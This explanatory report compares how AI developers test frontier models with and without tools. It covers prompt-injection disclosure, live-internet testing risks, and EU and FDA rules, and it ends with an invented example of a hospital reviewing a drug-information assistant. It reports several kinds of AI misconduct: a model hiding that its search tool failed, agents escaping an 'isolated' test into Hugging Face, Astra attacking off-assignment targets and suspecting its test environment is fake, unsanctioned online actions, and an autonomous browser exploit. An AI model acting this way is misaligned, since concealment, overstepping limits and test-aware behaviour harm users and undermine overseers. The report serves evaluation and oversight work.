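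The cyber test results appear to conflict. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and let it work without guidance. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and, after 29 hours, used them to run its own code outside the browser's protections. That build lacked some of the usual defences, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although the model solved 86 of 226 challenges.

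OpenAI's highest rating, Critical, depends partly on whether a model can break into hardened systems, so a reviewer with only Irregular's results might have rated Astra lower. Web access may not explain the difference, because the targets, working time and number of helper agents may also have differed. Repeating the browser test without web access would have helped to separate these causes.

Both companies test image input with virology questions, some of which come with a picture. Astra answered 55.8% correctly and Opus 5 about 59%. Neither company gives separate scores for questions with and without pictures, or repeats the questions with the pictures removed. The exam studies found that models can often answer image questions from the text alone, so these scores are weak evidence about how well either model reads a laboratory photograph.

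OpenAI also tests whether a model discloses that a tool has failed. It gives the model a task that normally requires search, makes search unavailable and checks the final answer. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose the problem 77.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for Astra. OpenAI runs this test without the instructions it includes in its own apps to discourage such deception, so Sol may do better in those apps. A company that builds its own product on Sol would have to write similar instructions itself.

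### Why a test without tools can understate the danger

Many dangerous tasks have several steps, and a model that fails at one step fails at the whole task. Suppose a task has five steps and a model without search gets each one right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If search raises the success rate for each step to 95%, it completes the task 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If the review set its danger threshold at a 50% completion rate, the model alone would pass, but the product with search would fail.

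Search can supply a missing fact, and a tool for running code lets the model find and correct its own mistakes. More time helps for the same reason. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, the software prompted Opus 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early without fully succeeding. The model reached an average of 10.14 of the 16 stages with these reminders and 9.62 without them.

OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because longer runs or different software might reveal more ability. But a score can also be too high. Astra scored 100% on one hacking benchmark, and OpenAI suspects that the model had already learned some of the flaws in training. A model with web access may also look up the answers during the test. A reviewer therefore needs results both with and without tools.

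Refusals can also hide a capability. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge related to biological weapons and set a threshold of 80%, or 48 correct answers. The published percentages imply that the model answered 38 correctly, declined 16 and got six wrong. The table shows how counting refusals differently changes the result.

| How the 16 refusals count | Score |
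|---|---|
| As wrong | 63% |
| Left out | 86% |
| As correct | 90% |

OpenAI bases its conclusion on the last method, which is the cautious choice. Testing a version of the model without refusals would give a more direct answer, and OpenAI does this in its tests of the Critical level in biology.

A test with tools can also overstate what a model can do in practice. Opus 5 roughly matched or slightly outperformed Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests. But when Anthropic asked each model to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in the other, because it kept checking its own work. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but they show why a good score on short, well-defined tasks may not carry over to a long project.

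### When a new product inherits an old review

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can follow up by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI had reviewed the model four weeks earlier, but this configuration was new.

OpenAI repeated some of its tests, including those for broken search and ignored warnings, and wrote new ones for problems that come with continuous work. One new test sent the agent 500 simulated emails per run, about a third of them hostile, and OpenAI recorded no successful attack. Another gave an agent a series of tasks, each with its own limits. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last and in 19.7% of runs with ten in between, an increase that a review of single tasks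 would have missed.

OpenAI did not repeat the dangerous-capability tests in biology and cybersecurity, and it kept Astra's ratings. This changes little for cybersecurity, because Astra already has the highest rating. In biology, Astra is rated High, so a more capable configuration could in principle reach Critical. Dots add longer runs and different software, among other things, and OpenAI names both as possible reasons why its tests understate a model's capabilities. Astra's scores were below all four Critical thresholds, in some cases far below, so a different rating seems unlikely, but new tests would be better evidence.

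Anthropic took a similar shortcut with Opus 5. For biology, it held no expert red-teaming sessions or trials with human participants, because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5. This saves months of work and is reasonable if the Mythos 5 review was sound and Opus 5 is in fact no more capable. But any mistake in that review carries over to Opus 5.

### What developers disclose

Companies choose what to publish about hostile instructions in web pages and files. The technology news site VentureBeat compared their disclosures in February 2026. Anthropic had published attack success rates for separate settings, with and without safeguards. OpenAI had published benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google had described improvements in Gemini 3 but gave no absolute rates.

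VentureBeat repeated the comparison after Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May.

| Developer and model | Settings with a published injection result | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Four: tool use, coding, screen control, browser | Attack success rate |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | One: connectors, which link the model to other services | Share of attacks resisted |
| Google, Gemini 3 models | None | "Increased resistance", without a figure |
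| Meta, Llama | One: a public test of agent tasks | Attack success rate with and without separate filters |

The choice of units can make a large change look small. OpenAI's score fell from 0.998 for an earlier model to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which means the share of attacks that succeeded rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI did not present this as a decline, while Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 had done worse than its predecessor in coding.

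The table was out of date for OpenAI by September. OpenAI's Astra card drops the connectors test as too easy for recent models and adds a Gray Swan result that covers coding, tool use and screen control. That result is a combined figure for a version with safeguards on, whereas Anthropic ran its models without safeguards, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's Opus 5 card keeps the same four settings.

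A blank in such a table is evidence of neither weakness nor strength, because a buyer can't tell why the figure is missing. The company might never have run the test, or it might have withheld a good result to avoid helping attackers or attracting alarming coverage. VentureBeat itself began its article with the 31.5% success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser. A missing figure would suggest a bad result if disclosure carried little risk and every company measured the same thing, but publishing a frank figure can bring such coverage, and each company designs its own tests.

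A published figure may also cover a different product from the one a customer uses. VentureBeat warns that Anthropic's much lower browser rate of 0.5% with safeguards applies to the company's own Chrome extension and office agent. Customers who use the model through the programming interface don't get those safeguards automatically.

### The risks of testing on the live internet

Browsing products are tested most realistically on the real internet, but an agent's mistakes there can affect people who never agreed to take part. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned online actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). That is too many runs to treat as a rare accident, though the rate would probably differ with other models and tasks.

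Disconnecting a test from the internet reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI traces the incident to the hardest problems in ExploitGym, and it now uses a version of the test that stays offline and prevents the agent from installing extra software.

Another option is to simulate the internet. In one of the Institute's tests of Astra, other language models wrote the responses to everything Astra did, so nobody outside could be harmed. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out access more explicitly, so clear limits evidently help. But Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, so it might behave differently on real websites. The Institute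 was still investigating this.

For many reviews, a saved copy of the relevant pages is enough. If a test needs the live web, the reviewer can limit the agent to a list of sites, block it from logging in or sending anything, and have someone watch who can stop the run. Each limit makes the test less like ordinary use, so the published result should list the limits used.

### European rules and American medical devices

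The European Union's AI Act covers inputs and tools in two of its annexes. Annex XI lists the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep and give to the EU's AI Office on request. The documents must describe the types of input and output, such as text or images. For models with "systemic risk", the category with the strictest duties, they must also explain how the developer evaluated the model. The annex also mentions tools, but only in the sense of what another company needs to build the model into a product.

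Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider when it decides whether a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk. The list includes the model's input and output types, its level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The law therefore treats access to tools as something that can make a model more dangerous.

Neither annex explicitly requires developers to record whether search was on for each result, although officials could ask for this as part of the evaluation method. Developers that sign a more specific, voluntary code of practice from July 2025 agree to test a model with tool access equivalent to what they expect it to have in use. Most of the documents under Annex XI stay confidential, so a hospital cannot check them before it buys.

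Medical regulators look at the finished product and its purpose. In the United States, the maker of an FDA-cleared medical device generally needs a new clearance for a major change in its intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that uses AI, the maker can submit a plan of future changes, with the tests that each change must pass and an assessment of the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

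One example in FDA guidance of a change that might suit such a plan is adding new sources of the same type of signal. Letting a text-only assistant read X-rays would add a new type of input and a new function, so that change would probably need its own application.

The FDA may never review many drug-information assistants. American law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device, provided that the professionals can check the basis for its recommendations and the software does not analyse medical images. Adding image input can therefore turn an exempt assistant into a regulated device. A photograph of a patient's rash probably counts as a medical image, though one of a drug's box probably doesn't. If the assistant is exempt, the hospital's own review may be the only one that covers the finished product.

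### A hospital's drug-information assistant

Suppose an American hospital buys an assistant that answers pharmacists' questions about doses, interactions and warnings. The vendor has built it on a large developer's model. The table shows what the hospital's review should record and which changes should lead to new tests. The entries are invented.

| What to record | Example entry | What should trigger new tests |
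|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated version, as well as the product name | Any new version: full review |
| Knowledge cutoff | May 2026, according to the developer | A changed date, which usually means a new model |
| Web search | On for every question | Search switched off, or left to the model to decide: full review |
| Permitted sites | The official database of drug labels and the hospital's own drug list | A new site: tests of answers that use it |
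| File types | Typed text and PDFs, but no images | Images or scans: full review |
| Access and actions | No patient records, no email | Any new access or action: full review |
| Instructions and safeguards | The vendor's instructions, a filter on answers, and the programming interface in use | A change to any of these: tests of refusals, hostile documents and ordinary questions |
| Test date and results | 5 October 2026, 300 questions, with every error listed | Six months without a review |

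The developer's card can help with questions that a hospital is not equipped to test, such as whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The hospital should save the version of the card it relied on. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's health test scores because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration. A hospital that had copied the scores on release day would have had wrong scores for almost three weeks.

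The hospital's own tests should include drug labels that changed after the model's knowledge cutoff, because the model can answer questions about older labels from its training, which can hide a search failure. Testers should also block search for a few questions and check that the assistant says it could not look up the label. These tests pose little risk to outsiders because the assistant can only read a short list of sites.

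Suppose the vendor adds image input in November, so that pharmacists can photograph a box. The October review doesn't cover image input, even if the model is the same. The assistant could misread the strength, describe a photograph that failed to upload or follow instructions printed in a picture. Pharmacists might also start sending pictures of patients' skin, which could change the product's legal status. The hospital should keep the feature off until it has tested the assistant with the right picture, the wrong picture and no picture.

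Other changes are harder to notice. The vendor might save money by letting the model decide when to search, and the screen would look the same. Ordinary updates to the label database don't require a new review, but they are useful for a weekly check. Each week, a pharmacist could ask 50 questions about recently changed labels and report a problem if four or more answers are wrong.

If the assistant normally gets 2% of such questions wrong, this rule would give a false alarm in about one week in 56. If the error rate rose to 10%, the rule would detect the increase in the first week about 75% of the time. Staff might already have used the altered assistant for several days by then, so the contract should also require the vendor to announce any change to the items in the table before making it.
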